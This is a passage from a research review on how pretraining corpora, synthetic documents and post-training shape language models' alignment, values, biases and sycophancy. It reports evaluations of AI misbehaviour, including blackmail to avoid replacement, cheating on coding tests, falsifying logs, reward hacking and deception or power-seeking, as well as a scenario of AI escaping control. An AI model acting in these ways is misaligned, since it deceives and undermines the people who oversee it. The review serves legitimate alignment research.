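All the versions then went through the same SFT and DPO. The team also trained versions with the synthetic documents added only late, during midtraining or in an extra billion tokens of training after it. These late versions used about 500 million synthetic tokens instead of 5.5 billion. The next table shows how often the models made misaligned choices on the questions with matching documents. The last column shows the results with a system prompt, a standing instruction at the start of a conversation, describing the model as a helpful, honest and harmless AI assistant.

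| Pretraining data | Base model | After post-training | After post-training, with system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 35% | 34% |
| Text about AI removed | 31% | 31% | 28% |
| Aligned stories throughout | 9% | 13% | 9% |
| Aligned stories in midtraining only | 6% | 24% | 14% |
| Aligned stories after midtraining only | 1% | 15% | 9% |
| Misaligned stories throughout | 51% | 27% | 21% |
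| Misaligned stories in midtraining only | 67% | 45% | 42% |
| Misaligned stories after midtraining only | 74% | 46% | 43% |

With the system prompt, the finished model trained on aligned stories throughout still chose the misaligned action 24 percentage points less often than the unfiltered model. The gap between their base models was 36 points, so about two thirds of the effect persisted. About half persisted when the stories were added only in midtraining, but this took less than a tenth as much synthetic text, so each token had much more influence. A developer with an existing base model could get most of the benefit without pretraining it again.

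In this pipeline, adding the aligned stories affected the finished model more than post-training did, since post-training lowered the unfiltered model's rate by only 11 points. The comparison favours pretraining, though, because the safety examples in post-training were mostly about refusing harmful requests, while the questions, like the aligned stories, were about deception and power-seeking. Tice and colleagues think this mismatch may also explain why their most aligned base models got slightly worse in post-training.

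Two of three existing models given the same test did about as well without any special documents. With the system prompt, the finished version of OLMo 2 7B chose the misaligned action 8% of the time, and OLMo 3 7B did so 13% of the time. Aligned stories are therefore one way to get a low rate on these questions, but ordinary pipelines with better data or more training can also achieve one.

Surprisingly, the model trained on misaligned stories throughout ended up less misaligned than the unfiltered one, at 21% against 34%. Tice and colleagues point to earlier work suggesting that a model that has seen a lot of bad behaviour represents it more distinctly, which makes it easier for post-training to suppress. If that were the full explanation, adding misaligned stories late might also help, but it made the finished model worse. There was another oddity before post-training. The misalignment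 rate of the model trained on these stories throughout dropped sharply in the first 2,000 steps of midtraining, although the share of misaligned stories had not changed. The team found no error in their set-up that would explain the drop. The result may also be chance, since there was only one run of each version, and it is not strong enough evidence to justify adding misaligned stories to a corpus.

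### A test with a larger model

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, describes an attempt to repeat the effect in a pipeline closer to a commercial one. The researchers started with three copies of a pretrained model the size of o4-mini, a small reasoning model. They trained one copy on 230,000 of the aligned documents from Tice and colleagues, about 340 million tokens, and another on the same number of misaligned documents. The third copy skipped this step. All three then went through SFT and reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and reasoning problems. The researchers left out safety training because it could have strengthened or hidden the effect of the documents.

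On the multiple-choice questions from Tice and colleagues, the copy trained on aligned documents did best and the copy trained on misaligned documents did worst, as expected. The gaps between copies were smaller than in the original experiment, and smaller still on the textbook questions. All three copies chose the aligned action far more often than the original models had.

The researchers then ran seven evaluations in which the model writes a reply. These tested, for example, whether it followed OpenAI's published rules for model behaviour, deceived users in conversations taken from ChatGPT, or would blackmail someone to avoid being replaced. On five of the seven, the copies trained on aligned and misaligned documents performed about the same. The copy trained on aligned documents did better on the blackmail test, while the one trained on misaligned documents did better on a test of concern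 for people's long-term well-being. Both did at least as well as the copy trained on neither. OpenAI suggests that training on documents about alignment at all may matter more here than whether those documents are aligned or misaligned.

The three copies' average scores did not differ significantly on agentic tasks, in which the model takes actions instead of only replying. These tasks included coding problems that a model could pass only by cheating, and opportunities to falsify logs. Additional reinforcement learning had a larger effect than the documents did, and it raised the scores on every chat evaluation except blackmail.

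### Why the two experiments differ

| | Tice and colleagues | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 6.9 billion parameters | About the size of o4-mini |
| Synthetic documents | 5.5 billion tokens, or 500 million if added late | 340 million tokens |
| Insertion point | Throughout, in midtraining or just after it | Between pretraining and post-training |
| Post-training | SFT and DPO, with some safety examples | SFT and RLVR, without safety examples |
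| Tests | Multiple choice | Multiple choice, chat and agentic tasks |

The kind of test explains more of the difference between the two teams' results than anything else. OpenAI's three copies differed in the expected order on multiple-choice questions but not consistently on other tests, even though the model, documents and training did not change between tests. Tice and colleagues did not run agentic tests because their models were too weak for them. Where both teams used the same questions, their results point in the same direction.

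Scale could partly explain the smaller gap on the shared questions, because OpenAI's copies already chose the aligned action most of the time, which left less room for the documents to make a difference. The amount of data could matter too. 340 million tokens is not far below the 500 million that were enough for a large effect in the smaller model, but o4-mini's pretraining corpus was presumably much bigger, so the documents would have been a smaller share of it.

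The timing of the documents is a less likely explanation for the results on these questions. OpenAI added its documents at almost the same point in training as the latest insertion in the original experiment, which lowered the finished model's misalignment rate as much as including aligned stories throughout pretraining did. Adding the documents earlier might still have changed the chat and agentic results, but neither team tested this.

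Post-training is a more likely explanation. Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers could have pushed all three copies towards similar behaviour, whatever their pretraining data. OpenAI's model also reasoned before answering, so it could revise its initial choice. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to apply OpenAI's post-training to the 6.9-billion-parameter models, or pretrain OpenAI's model on a corpus that included aligned documents from the start.

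### Values in the corpus from the first token

In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) added text in the assistant's own voice to the pretraining corpus, whereas stories about AI systems only describe how such systems behave. They inserted a short first-person comment, averaging 53 tokens, into about 10% of the documents. Each comment responds to the preceding text in light of a written constitution, a list of values the assistant should hold. The marker before each comment is the same one that opens the assistant's turn in later conversations. Half of the annotated text was harmful and half harmless. The comments made up about 0.55% of the training tokens.

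The team trained models of 3 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens. One version was trained on the comments throughout pretraining, and another only in midtraining. The two learned from exactly the same tokens, so the comparison isolates timing better than the one by Tice and colleagues, in which the early version also had more synthetic text. However, the midtraining version processed the annotated documents a second time, as context for the comments. All versions then had the same SFT on 300,000 conversations, with answers written to express the values in the constitution.

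The team tested the models' values with moral dilemmas that the training data had not targeted. In one, an AI discovers fabricated results in the trial of a life-saving drug and must either report them or hide them so that patients can keep getting the drug. The model trained on the comments from the start chose the risky option 18 percentage points less often than a model trained without comments, and 19 points less often than the midtraining version. It also ranked truthfulness and justice highest among its values, while the other two ranked learning and creativity highest.

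For smaller models, with 1.7 billion parameters and 100 billion training tokens, the corresponding gains were only about 2 and 4 points. The increase with scale is an encouraging sign that the method could work at larger scales, but it is based on two sizes and one training run of each version.

Timing had the opposite effect on jailbreaks, prompts designed to get a model to comply with requests it should refuse. Comments added in midtraining protected the 3-billion-parameter model at least as well as comments included from the start. Minder, Jiao and colleagues had reported in a preliminary post that early comments worked better in the smaller model, but the full paper replaces that result.

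These findings only partly agree with those of Tice and colleagues, who got most of the benefit from late documents. This may be because stories that closely match the test questions can teach a model the expected answers late in training, while comments on miscellaneous web pages have to teach it something more general to affect how it handles an unfamiliar dilemma. The two teams also used different models and post-training, so this explanation is a guess.

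The comments from the start improved the choices in dilemmas only when the SFT answers resembled them. When the team used the original answers from public datasets instead, the advantage over the model without comments largely disappeared. The corpus and the SFT data therefore interact, which makes it hard to credit either one alone. (Minder and colleagues had earlier found that using a different assistant marker in post-training was enough to remove the benefit against jailbreaks. In the full paper, matching the marker made little difference.)

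The team also checked whether the finished assistant could use something learned only in pretraining. They removed every SFT example that cited a particular article of the constitution, then gave the models prompts to which that article applied. The model trained with comments from the start still cited the article 21% as often as it did after the full SFT, while the model trained without comments never cited it. This suggests that at least some of what the model learned in pretraining carried over into the assistant's replies.

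Raising the share of safety examples in SFT from zero to 60% improved the models' resistance to jailbreaks but hardly changed their measured values. Minder and colleagues conclude that post-training cannot install values that a model did not learn in pretraining, but their evidence doesn't support such a general claim. They varied only one kind of safety example and tried neither preference optimisation nor reinforcement learning. They also measured values through the probabilities the models assigned to given options, because the models often hedged or refused when they wrote freely. OpenAI found that effects seen in multiple-choice answers may not appear in chat and agentic tasks, and nobody has tested these models on such tasks.

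### Does later training bring the base model back?

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Language Models Resist Alignment* that pretraining has a lasting effect on a model because it uses so much data. They use the term "elasticity" for an aligned model's tendency to move back towards its pretrained behaviour after a small amount of further fine-tuning.

They derive it by treating a language model as a compressor. A token to which the model gives probability $p$ takes $-\log_2 p$ bits to store, so a model that predicts a dataset well also compresses it well. Let $\mathcal{D}_1$ be the pretraining data, $\mathcal{D}_2$ the much smaller alignment data and $\mathcal{D}_3$ a still smaller set for later fine-tuning. Let $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$ measure how badly the model compresses the first two. As the third set grows, both get worse, at rates related by

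$$\frac{d\gamma_2}{dl} = \Theta\!\left(k\,\frac{d\gamma_1}{dl}\right), \qquad k = \frac{|\mathcal{D}_1|}{|\mathcal{D}_2|}, \quad l = \frac{|\mathcal{D}_3|}{|\mathcal{D}_2|},$$

where $\Theta$ means "equal up to a constant factor". In the pipeline of Tice and colleagues, with 550 billion tokens before post-training and about 4 billion in SFT, $k$ is nearly 140. Later fine-tuning would then damage the model's fit to the SFT data roughly 140 times as fast as its fit to the corpus, apart from that constant. Ji and colleagues compare the two datasets to springs in series, where the stiffer spring stretches less under the same force.

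The theorem assumes that the model learns all three datasets together. In real training, the model learns them one after another, and the experiments with early and late documents show that the order matters. The theorem also treats every token alike, but after 500 billion tokens of web text, training on 500 million tokens of stories about AI substantially changed the base model's answers to questions about AI.

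Ji and colleagues also report experiments, which *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) summarises. Training an aligned model back towards unaligned behaviour gave a lower loss than training it in the other direction. Models that had seen more good examples behaved better at first but deteriorated faster when the researchers fine-tuned them on bad ones. The effect was stronger in larger models. These results concern fine-tuning on data that oppose the alignment training, which is a harsher test than most models will face.

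Tice and colleagues tried milder fine-tuning, training their finished models on another 728 million tokens of multiple-choice questions and Python code and measuring misalignment along the way. Misalignment generally stayed at its post-training level and did not return to the base models' rates. This is evidence against elasticity as a general law, but it is weaker than it seems because the multiple-choice questions came from data the models had already seen in midtraining and SFT.

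Minder and colleagues fine-tuned their assistants on 60,000 chemistry examples. Every version then made worse choices in dilemmas, though the versions with comments from the start still did better than the others. On one set of harmful requests, the share of successful attacks rose from about 2% to between 20% and 60%. Adding back 3,000 safety examples from the original SFT brought that share back to about 2% and restored most of the models' performance on values.

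### Early data can have a hidden benefit

Feng, Ghosal and colleagues (2026), in *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning*, studied the same question with tighter controls and simpler material. They pretrained models on web text, post-trained them on a second domain, such as text about music, and then fine-tuned them on a third, such as chemistry. They then measured how much of the second domain the models had forgotten. In some runs, they also mixed part or all of the post-training data into the pretraining corpus.

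Including music data in pretraining made almost no difference to the loss on music when post-training ran until the model stopped improving. But when the models were then trained on chemistry, those that had seen more of the music data in pretraining forgot less of it. A developer who evaluated the models right after post-training would have concluded that changing the pretraining data had no effect.

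The models with early exposure had seen more music data in total, so Feng and colleagues repeated the experiment with a fixed amount, split between pretraining and post-training. Moving data from post-training to pretraining then raised the loss right after post-training but still reduced how much the model forgot later. They conclude that the best split gives some data to each stage. Most of their experiments used a model with 135 million parameters, with checks at 1 billion, and they measured only loss on text. Whether a value such as honesty lasts for the same reason is an open question, but Minder and colleagues' early version kept its lead after chemistry training, which fits the pattern.

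### Values that post-training wears away

Post-training data also affect how much of an earlier change survives. Seawell, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Helpfulness Hurts*, started with a Llama 3.1 8B model that had been midtrained on 3,000 synthetic documents about compassion for animals. This model scored 60% on a test of how a model's answers treat animals' interests. The plain base model scored 10% in *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026), though perhaps not on the same set of questions.

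They then trained copies on 5,000 examples each. After SFT on general helpfulness data, the compassion score fell to 36%. After SFT on coding data, it was 65%, not significantly different from before. GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that scores several answers to the same prompt against each other, lowered the score to 15% with helpfulness prompts and 30% with coding prompts, although it used only 1,500 prompts.

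In one example, a farmer asks about culling wild horses. The helpfulness-trained copy recommends culling and fencing and gives a budget. The coding-trained copy describes culling as possibly the most effective way to reduce numbers quickly, but also discusses fertility control, relocation and how hard it is to kill the horses humanely.

The result has other possible explanations. The helpfulness dataset used for SFT has known quality problems, and the copy trained on it also did badly on the test's control questions, scoring 22%, down from 56% before SFT. It may have become a worse model overall. In the GRPO comparison, the two copies had different reward models as well as different prompts. Seawell and colleagues acknowledge both problems. They also report that coding data preserved general moral reasoning much better, by 25.5 points on 67 English questions, but the gap was only 2.8 points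 in their multilingual run of the same benchmark, which also included 67 English questions. The compassion scores come from only 30 English questions, though the gap between the SFT copies also appeared on 84 questions in other languages.

Even with these doubts, the study shows how little data it can take to undo a change made before post-training. It also suggests a simpler explanation than elasticity for when this happens. Fine-tuning on conversations changes how the model answers people, which is where compassion would show, while fine-tuning on code mostly changes other behaviour. The pretraining corpus was the same size in both cases.

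### Is pretraining a minority influence?

AI Futures Project's *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* argues that pretraining is "a minority influence" on a model's alignment and that both parts of post-training, the teaching of values and the reinforcement learning on problems, matter much more. The group was responding to readers of its published scenario in which AI escapes human control, some of whom objected that such stories might help to cause what they describe.

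The group, writing when Claude 4 was current, bases part of its argument on how assistants behave. It observes that Claude acts much as Anthropic trained it to and very little like a robot from a film. Claude even appears to share Anthropic's interest in animal welfare, which most web text doesn't reflect. Some of Claude's faults, such as flattering users, seem to come more from what post-training rewarded than from anything in the pretraining corpus.

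In one experiment, researchers at Anthropic trained Claude on invented documents in which Claude habitually exploits flaws in its tasks to get a high score. This made Claude more likely to exploit such flaws, but even simple post-training aimed at behaviour removed most of the effect. AI Futures Project expects reinforcement learning to take up a growing share of computing power and assumes that its share of influence on values will grow too, though it admits that it has no formal argument for this.

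Later experiments support some of this. In OpenAI's results on chat and agentic tasks, the documents mattered less than the reinforcement learning that followed, which is close to what the group would have predicted. The objection was about ordinary web text about AI, and the effect of that text also seems modest. In the experiment by Tice and colleagues, removing it lowered the finished model's misalignment rate with the system prompt from 34% to 28%. The removed text made up 9% of the corpus, and a single scenario is a tiny fraction of that.

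The aligned stories made up about 1% of the corpus and cut the finished model's rate from 34% to 9%, which is harder to reconcile with a general claim that pretraining has little influence. Adding 500 million tokens at the very end of base-model training produced the same result, so the link between compute and influence also looks weak. Deliberate changes to the corpus can affect the finished model a good deal, even if the text that happens to be on the web has only a small effect.

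AI Futures Project partly anticipated this, noting that if stories about bad AI can make models worse, stories about good AI should make them better, and that developers could use this effect. One reader objected that the post was still too dismissive, because a model in a situation unlike anything in post-training may fall back on the characters it learned from the corpus. If so, pretraining should have the most influence in unfamiliar situations. Results on the dilemmas used by Minder and colleagues fit this prediction, but results on OpenAI's agentic tasks do not, even though OpenAI's post-training contained no safety examples that could have covered those tasks.

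## Which traits follow the base model when the fine-tuning data are swapped?

Researchers can also compare the influence of base models and fine-tuning data without pretraining a model, by fine-tuning two existing base models on each of two datasets. A trait that comes from the fine-tuning data should appear in both models trained on that data, while one that comes from the base model should remain when the data are changed. Such experiments measure average influence across the base models and datasets the researchers choose.

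### Cross-tuning

*Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025) calls this design cross-tuning and uses it to study cognitive biases, the systematic errors of judgment that psychologists have catalogued in people. The researchers used two base models, OLMo-7B from the Allen Institute for AI and T5-11B, an older model from Google. They also used two datasets. Tulu-2 is a curated collection of dialogues with an assistant, and Flan turns more than 1,000 language-processing tasks into single questions with answers. Official assistants already existed for two of the pairings, OLMo with Tulu-2 and T5 with Flan. The researchers fine-tuned each model on each dataset with three random seeds, which gave them 12 new models.

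They scored each model on 32 biases by comparing its answer to a neutral question with its answer to a version containing an addition that would mislead a person. In the anchoring test, a manager decides what share of the testing equipment to give to a new procedure. The misleading version first asks whether the manager intends to allocate more than 74%. A model that then chooses a higher share than it did in the neutral version gets a positive score. Scores run from −1 to 1, and a score near zero means the addition had no systematic effect.

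A model's 32 scores place it at a point in a 32-dimensional space, so the researchers could check which models lie close together. Suppose we sort the models into two groups. For each model, let $a$ be its average distance to the others in its own group and $b$ its average distance to the models in the other group. Its silhouette score is

$$s = \frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}.$$

An average near 1 means two tight, well-separated groups, and an average near 0 means the groups overlap. The table gives the averages for different ways of sorting the models. In the last column, most biases contribute 200 scores, one per test scenario, instead of a single average.

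| Models grouped by | One score per bias | One score per scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.104 | 0.066 |
| Fine-tuning data | 0.028 | 0.034 |
| Chance | 0.014 | 0.006 |

The researchers also ran a clustering algorithm that split the models into two groups without using any information about how they were trained. On the scenario scores, the groups matched the two base models with only two exceptions.

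They then repeated the analysis on six assistants that other groups had built from Llama-2 7B and Mistral 7B, using either Tulu-2 or ShareGPT, a set of conversations with ChatGPT. Grouping by base model gave a silhouette score of 0.096, and grouping by data gave 0.014. These figures agree well with the main experiment but add limited support. Six models can be divided into two groups of three in only ten ways, so even the best possible division would not pass the researchers' 5% significance test.

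### How much the base model explains

Itzhak and colleagues conclude that biases come mainly from pretraining and that fine-tuning makes only minor adjustments. The evidence that pretraining matters more is convincing for these models, but the silhouette score of 0.1 is very low, which means the clusters are poorly separated. When models were compared on their scores for each bias, two with different base models were on average only 12% further apart than two with the same one, so models that shared a base model were still almost as far apart as models that did not. Two models with different fine-tuning data were on average 4% further apart than two with the same data.

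Some of that distance is due to chance. Three copies of OLMo, trained on Tulu-2 with different seeds, scored −0.53, −0.44 and 0.27 for status-quo bias, the preference for leaving things as they are, but all three scored 45% or 46% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Averaging over seeds helps, but the averages still correlated only moderately with the official assistants' scores, at 0.49 for OLMo and 0.59 for T5.

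The biases also behaved differently from one another. The next table shows the average over three seeds for each combination, along with the official assistants' scores. Belief bias means judging an argument by how believable it is instead of by its logic. The belief bias figures use one of the study's two measures.

| Bias | OLMo, Tulu-2 | OLMo, Flan | T5, Tulu-2 | T5, Flan | Official OLMo (Tulu-2) | Official T5 (Flan) |
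|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief bias | −0.20 | −0.23 | 0.08 | 0.10 | −0.32 | 0.50 |
| Framing effect | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.35 | 0.44 |
| Loss aversion | 0.19 | −0.09 | 0.17 | −0.02 | −0.02 | −0.04 |

Belief bias is the clearest case of a trait that follows the base model. All six fine-tuned OLMo models had negative scores and all six fine-tuned T5 models had positive ones, although the T5 scores were small. Before fine-tuning, neither base model showed the bias (0.04 for OLMo and −0.03 for T5). So a trait can follow the base model even when testing the base models reveals no difference between them.

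Loss aversion seems to follow the data, since it appeared in both base models when they were fine-tuned on Tulu-2 but not when they were fine-tuned on Flan. But the official OLMo assistant, which was also trained on Tulu-2, didn't show it. With 32 biases and so much variation between seeds, a few clear patterns would turn up by chance.

A more serious problem is that the new T5 models trained on Flan scored much lower on some biases than the official T5 assistant. The official assistant's framing score was 0.44, four times the new models' average. For in-group bias, the favouring of one's own group, it scored 0.90 against their 0.19. To save computing power, the researchers had used LoRA and cut Flan from 15 million examples to 350,000. They checked that their models kept at least 85% of the official assistants' improvement on MMLU, but MMLU tests knowledge, and much of the effect on biases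 seems to have been lost. With the full dataset, fine-tuning might have had a larger share of the influence.

"Pretraining" here also refers to the whole base model. T5 differs from OLMo in size and architecture as well as corpus, and it learned by filling in missing stretches of text instead of predicting the next token. Llama-2 and Mistral are much more alike in design, so the replication makes architecture a less likely explanation. Unlike the experiment by Tice and colleagues, however, it can't show that the corpus was responsible.

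### Ability on familiar and unfamiliar tasks

Bigoulaeva and colleagues offer parallel evidence for task ability. Their comparison of tuned models with base models given solved examples looks different depending on whether the tuning data covered the task. These are the scores for Llama-2 13B, in per cent:

| Task | Random baseline | Base model, no examples | Base model, with examples | Tuned model |
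|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social situations | 33 | 37 | 64 | 61 |
| Grade-school mathematics | 25 | 1 | 58 | 51 |
| Tracking seven shuffled objects | 14 | 15 | 14 | 13 |
| Judging causes | 50 | 47 | 50 | 46 |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 33 | 34 | 37 | 81 |

The tuning data contained none of the first four tasks. Tuning helped on those tasks about as much as putting a few examples in the prompt, and it didn't help where the examples didn't. On the last task, which was in the tuning data, the tuned model scored more than twice as high as the base model with examples.

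The team also varied the tasks in the tuning data, then tested whether the model could tell if a sentence answers a question. Guessing would score 50%. A model tuned only on tasks that involve writing text scored 54%. Adding other kinds of comprehension tasks raised this to 66%, and adding the tested task itself raised it to 74%. The trend was not statistically significant, which the researchers attributed to having tested only two tasks.

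Another test used the questions about social situations with their prompts translated into Scottish Gaelic. The tuned model and the base model given examples both fell to about 34%, close to chance. If tuning had taught a general skill of following instructions, independent of what the base model knew, the tuned model might have done better.

How much tuning appears to add also depends on the prompt. *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?* (Munjal, Christophe and colleagues, 2026) found that base models did better than tuned ones on grade-school mathematics when both had to reason step by step without examples. For Llama 3 70B, the tuned version was behind by almost 33%. Tuned models caught up or moved ahead only when the prompt included solved examples. The base model's score of 1% in the table is therefore partly a result of how the researchers prompted it.

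### Values that changed during post-training

*Where Do LLM Values Come From?* (2026), a study from the MATS training programme for AI safety researchers, follows Olmo 3 7B through its training pipeline. The Allen Institute has published the model's data and a checkpoint from every stage. The researchers gave each checkpoint 43,960 requests in which the answer had to favour one of two values from a list of 265. Another model rated how strongly each answer expressed the two values, and the researchers used a Bradley–Terry model to rank the values from these ratings.

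The ranking of values changed most during instruction SFT and DPO. SFT, whose data included safety examples, raised values such as "trauma responsiveness" and age-appropriateness. DPO lowered them again and raised others, such as "luxury" and "goal orientation", so the finished model did not give safety a high priority. RLVR changed little, perhaps because its rewards depended only on whether results were correct.

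Much of this may reflect how often the model refuses requests. For some values, the answers counted as expressing the value most strongly were mostly refusals, so a model that refuses more often will rank all of those values higher. The researchers wrote a second test with requests and sample answers that avoid refusals. On that test, changes in different values were still related, but less strongly.

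They also tried to predict the changes from the data. Their most consistent method uses a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. For DPO, they averaged the difference in activations between the preferred and rejected answers over the dataset, then compared the result with a direction representing each value. The values whose directions matched best should rise most. They tested this on several other models too, including copies of Llama 8B trained on narrow datasets about finance, medicine and sports.

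The predicted and actual rankings of changes usually correlated positively, but the researchers call their results "somewhat inconclusive". A general shift towards or away from refusing could explain much of the method's success. The method also predicts only which values will change more than others, not how large the changes will be, and it failed for some training runs.

Data alone may not be enough to predict how training will change a model. The researchers trained the SFT version of Olmo on public preference data in which the preferred answers were safer than the rejected ones. The model became less safe, because even the preferred answers were much less safe than what it would have written by itself. A model that was less safe to begin with might have improved on the same data. In another run, the researchers reversed the labels in a sample of Olmo's own DPO data, and this made the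 model safer more easily than the original labels had made it less safe.

The study never changes the base model, so it can't show how much a different one would have changed the final ranking. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) reports that reward models inherit biases from the base models they are built on, so the base model may also affect values indirectly.

### Stable answers and answers that depend on the prompt

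Similar-looking biases in a model's answers can come from different stages of training. In *Deep and shallow biases in language models*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2026) asked models to make 4,442 arbitrary choices, such as naming a random butterfly or number, 30 times each. They counted a model as biased if it gave one answer more than 65% of the time. Then they placed the same choice in 30 everyday situations. The SFT version of Olmo 3 7B always named the monarch butterfly when asked directly, and did so in 93% of the situations, for example when choosing a picture for a birthday invitation. It gave 42 as its random number 73% of the time when asked directly, but only 13% of the time in the situations. They call the butterfly a deep bias and the number a shallow one.

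Post-training added many shallow biases but few deep ones. The share of choices showing a shallow bias rose from 8.0% in the base model to 25.0% after SFT and 38.9% after DPO and RLVR, while the share showing a deep bias rose from 9.8% to 10.8% and then 12.6%. The deepest biases in the SFT model favoured the same answer as the base model 62% of the time, compared with 21% for the shallowest.

Further fine-tuning for variety reduced deep biases by 4.5 percentage points and shallow ones by 10.3, from which Vo and colleagues also conclude that deep biases are harder to remove. But there were fewer deep biases to begin with, and if both figures are shares of all choices, fine-tuning removed about two fifths of each kind.

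The tendency to give in to misleading hints seems to come mostly from post-training. Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*, gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a misleading cue, such as a user's remark that the answer is C. They counted how often a model that was right without the cue switched to the suggested answer when the cue was present. The base version of Llama 3.1 8B switched 11 times and the tuned version about 5,950 times. Gemma, Mistral and OLMo 2 showed the same pattern. Qwen 2.5 was the exception, with 5,580 switches in the base model and about 3,680 in the tuned one. This may be because its developers had used earlier tuned models to filter and write some of its pretraining data, but the experiment could not test this.

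The parts of the network involved may still come from pretraining. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) looked at attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, in the same Llama model. Seven of the ten earlier-layer heads with the most effect on agreement were also in the base model's top ten, as were nine of the ten in later layers. Tuning more than doubled the effect of the strongest early heads. Here, post-training seems to have made a rare behaviour common by strengthening something the base model already had.

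The table sorts the traits by what they mainly followed. Only cross-tuning changed both the base model and the data.

| Trait | Mainly followed | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Overall pattern of cognitive biases | Base model | Data swapped between base models |
| Ability on tasks missing from the tuning data | Base model | Base and tuned models |
| Favourite answers that survive rewording | Base model | Stages of one pipeline |
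| Ability on tasks in the tuning data | Fine-tuning data | Base and tuned models |
| Favourite answers that depend on wording | Post-training | Stages of one pipeline |
| Priority given to safety | Post-training | Stages of one pipeline |
| Giving way to a hint | Post-training, except in Qwen 2.5 | Base and tuned models |

Post-training may change the traits its data target and leave the rest to the base model. Neither Tulu-2 nor Flan was designed to alter cognitive biases, while Olmo's SFT data included examples meant to make the model safer. On this view, a trait may follow the base model only because nobody has tried to train it away. But post-training also made models more likely to repeat the number 42 and give in to bad hints, which presumably nobody intended.

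## Do example answers or preference training set a model's values?

A model could get its values from the example answers in SFT or from the preference data that usually follow. Researchers have tried to separate the two by testing a model repeatedly during each stage and by stopping training after SFT to see what is missing. Most of their results concern average influence, but some experiments come closer to the worst case because they use deliberately one-sided preference data or teacher models.

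### Tracking stances during training

Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, followed four base models through post-training: Llama 3 (3 and 8 billion parameters) and Qwen3 (4 and 8 billion). They asked many checkpoints of each model 550 questions, 50 on each of 11 topics such as immigration, abortion and the death penalty. The questions came from prompts by people in 75 countries and called for a judgment, such as whether a country should stop immigration. Each checkpoint answered each question five times. GPT-4o then estimated the probability that an answer supported the topic, opposed it or stayed neutral. Two of the researchers checked 100 of these ratings by hand and agreed with 92%.

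Let $v_s(T)$ be the average probability of stance $s$ on topic $T$. The researchers measured the effect of a training stage as the shift

$$M_s = v_s^{\text{after}}(T) - v_s^{\text{before}}(T).$$

The study compared two SFT datasets: WildChat, which contains real conversations between users and GPT-3.5, and Alpaca, which contains tasks with answers by text-davinci-003, another OpenAI model. SFT on WildChat raised Llama 3 3B's share of neutral answers on immigration by 38 percentage points. SFT on Alpaca changed that share by only 1 point but raised the share of supportive answers by 15 points.

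These results resemble the stances in the datasets. Among the WildChat conversations closest to the test questions, 72.3% were neutral, while 67% of the Alpaca examples were supportive. Of 500 neutral WildChat conversations the researchers examined, 62% were refusals and 38% were balanced discussions. Much of the neutrality the model learned was therefore probably a habit of declining to answer.

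The shift towards neutrality took about 9% of the training run. It may have happened even faster, because the researchers saved checkpoints every 500 steps in a run of about 6,000, and this was the first one. Some of the shift may reflect the base model learning to answer questions at all. Comparing the two datasets avoids this problem, and shows that the choice of SFT data changed the neutral share by 37 points.

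### Why ordinary preference data might change little

Bhatia and colleagues then trained the SFT models on UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF, two widely used preference datasets, with about 61,000 pairs from each. They used PPO, DPO and simple preference optimisation (SimPO), which drops the reference model. SimPO compares the average log-probability per token of the two answers and asks for a margin $\gamma$ between them:

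$$L_{\text{SimPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log \pi(y_w \mid x) - \frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log \pi(y_l \mid x) - \gamma\right).$$

They report that the stances from SFT mostly persisted, and conclude that preference optimisation rarely changes a model's values. They attribute this to the small *value gap* in ordinary preference data, meaning the chosen and rejected answers express nearly the same values. In most pairs, the two answers differed in length, tone or style but took almost the same stance.

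A simplified reward shows why this would matter. Suppose an answer's reward is $a\,q(y) + b\,v(y)$, where $q$ measures its style and $v$ its stance. The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards:

$$r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l) = a\,[q(y_w)-q(y_l)] + b\,[v(y_w)-v(y_l)].$$

If both answers take the same stance, the second term is zero for any value of $b$, so the label contains no information about which stance raters prefer. A dataset could contain thousands of strongly political answers and teach a model nothing about which stance to favour, if the two answers in each pair take the same one.

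### Preference pairs with opposite values

To test this explanation, the researchers collected 9,453 prompts and had Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct write two answers to each, one for and one against a given value. For example, when the prompt asks how to handle violent criminals, one answer calls the death penalty just and necessary, while the other recommends rehabilitation. They trained some models with the supporting answers labelled as better and others with the labels reversed.

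The next table compares how the share of supporting answers changes with ordinary UltraFeedback pairs and with the constructed pairs that favour support. The constructed-pair figures are for Llama 3 3B after SFT on WildChat, and the UltraFeedback figures appear to be for the same model.

| Topic | PPO, ordinary | PPO, constructed | DPO, ordinary | DPO, constructed | SimPO, ordinary | SimPO, constructed |
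|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | 0.05 | −0.01 | 0.07 | 0.84 | 0.11 | 0.43 |
| Immigration | 0.11 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.53 | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| Climate action | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.44 | 0.27 | 0.24 |

The DPO results fit the explanation very well. Ordinary preference pairs hardly changed the share of supporting answers, while pairs with opposite values changed it a great deal.

The results for the other two methods are hard to reconcile with the claim that ordinary data has a minimal effect. It raised support for climate action by 0.20 under PPO and 0.27 under SimPO. On immigration, SimPO with ordinary data raised support by 0.18, slightly more than SFT on Alpaca had. PPO had a larger effect with ordinary pairs than with the constructed ones on all three topics. Part of the reason may be that UltraFeedback has over six times as many pairs, so training on it took over six times as many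 steps.

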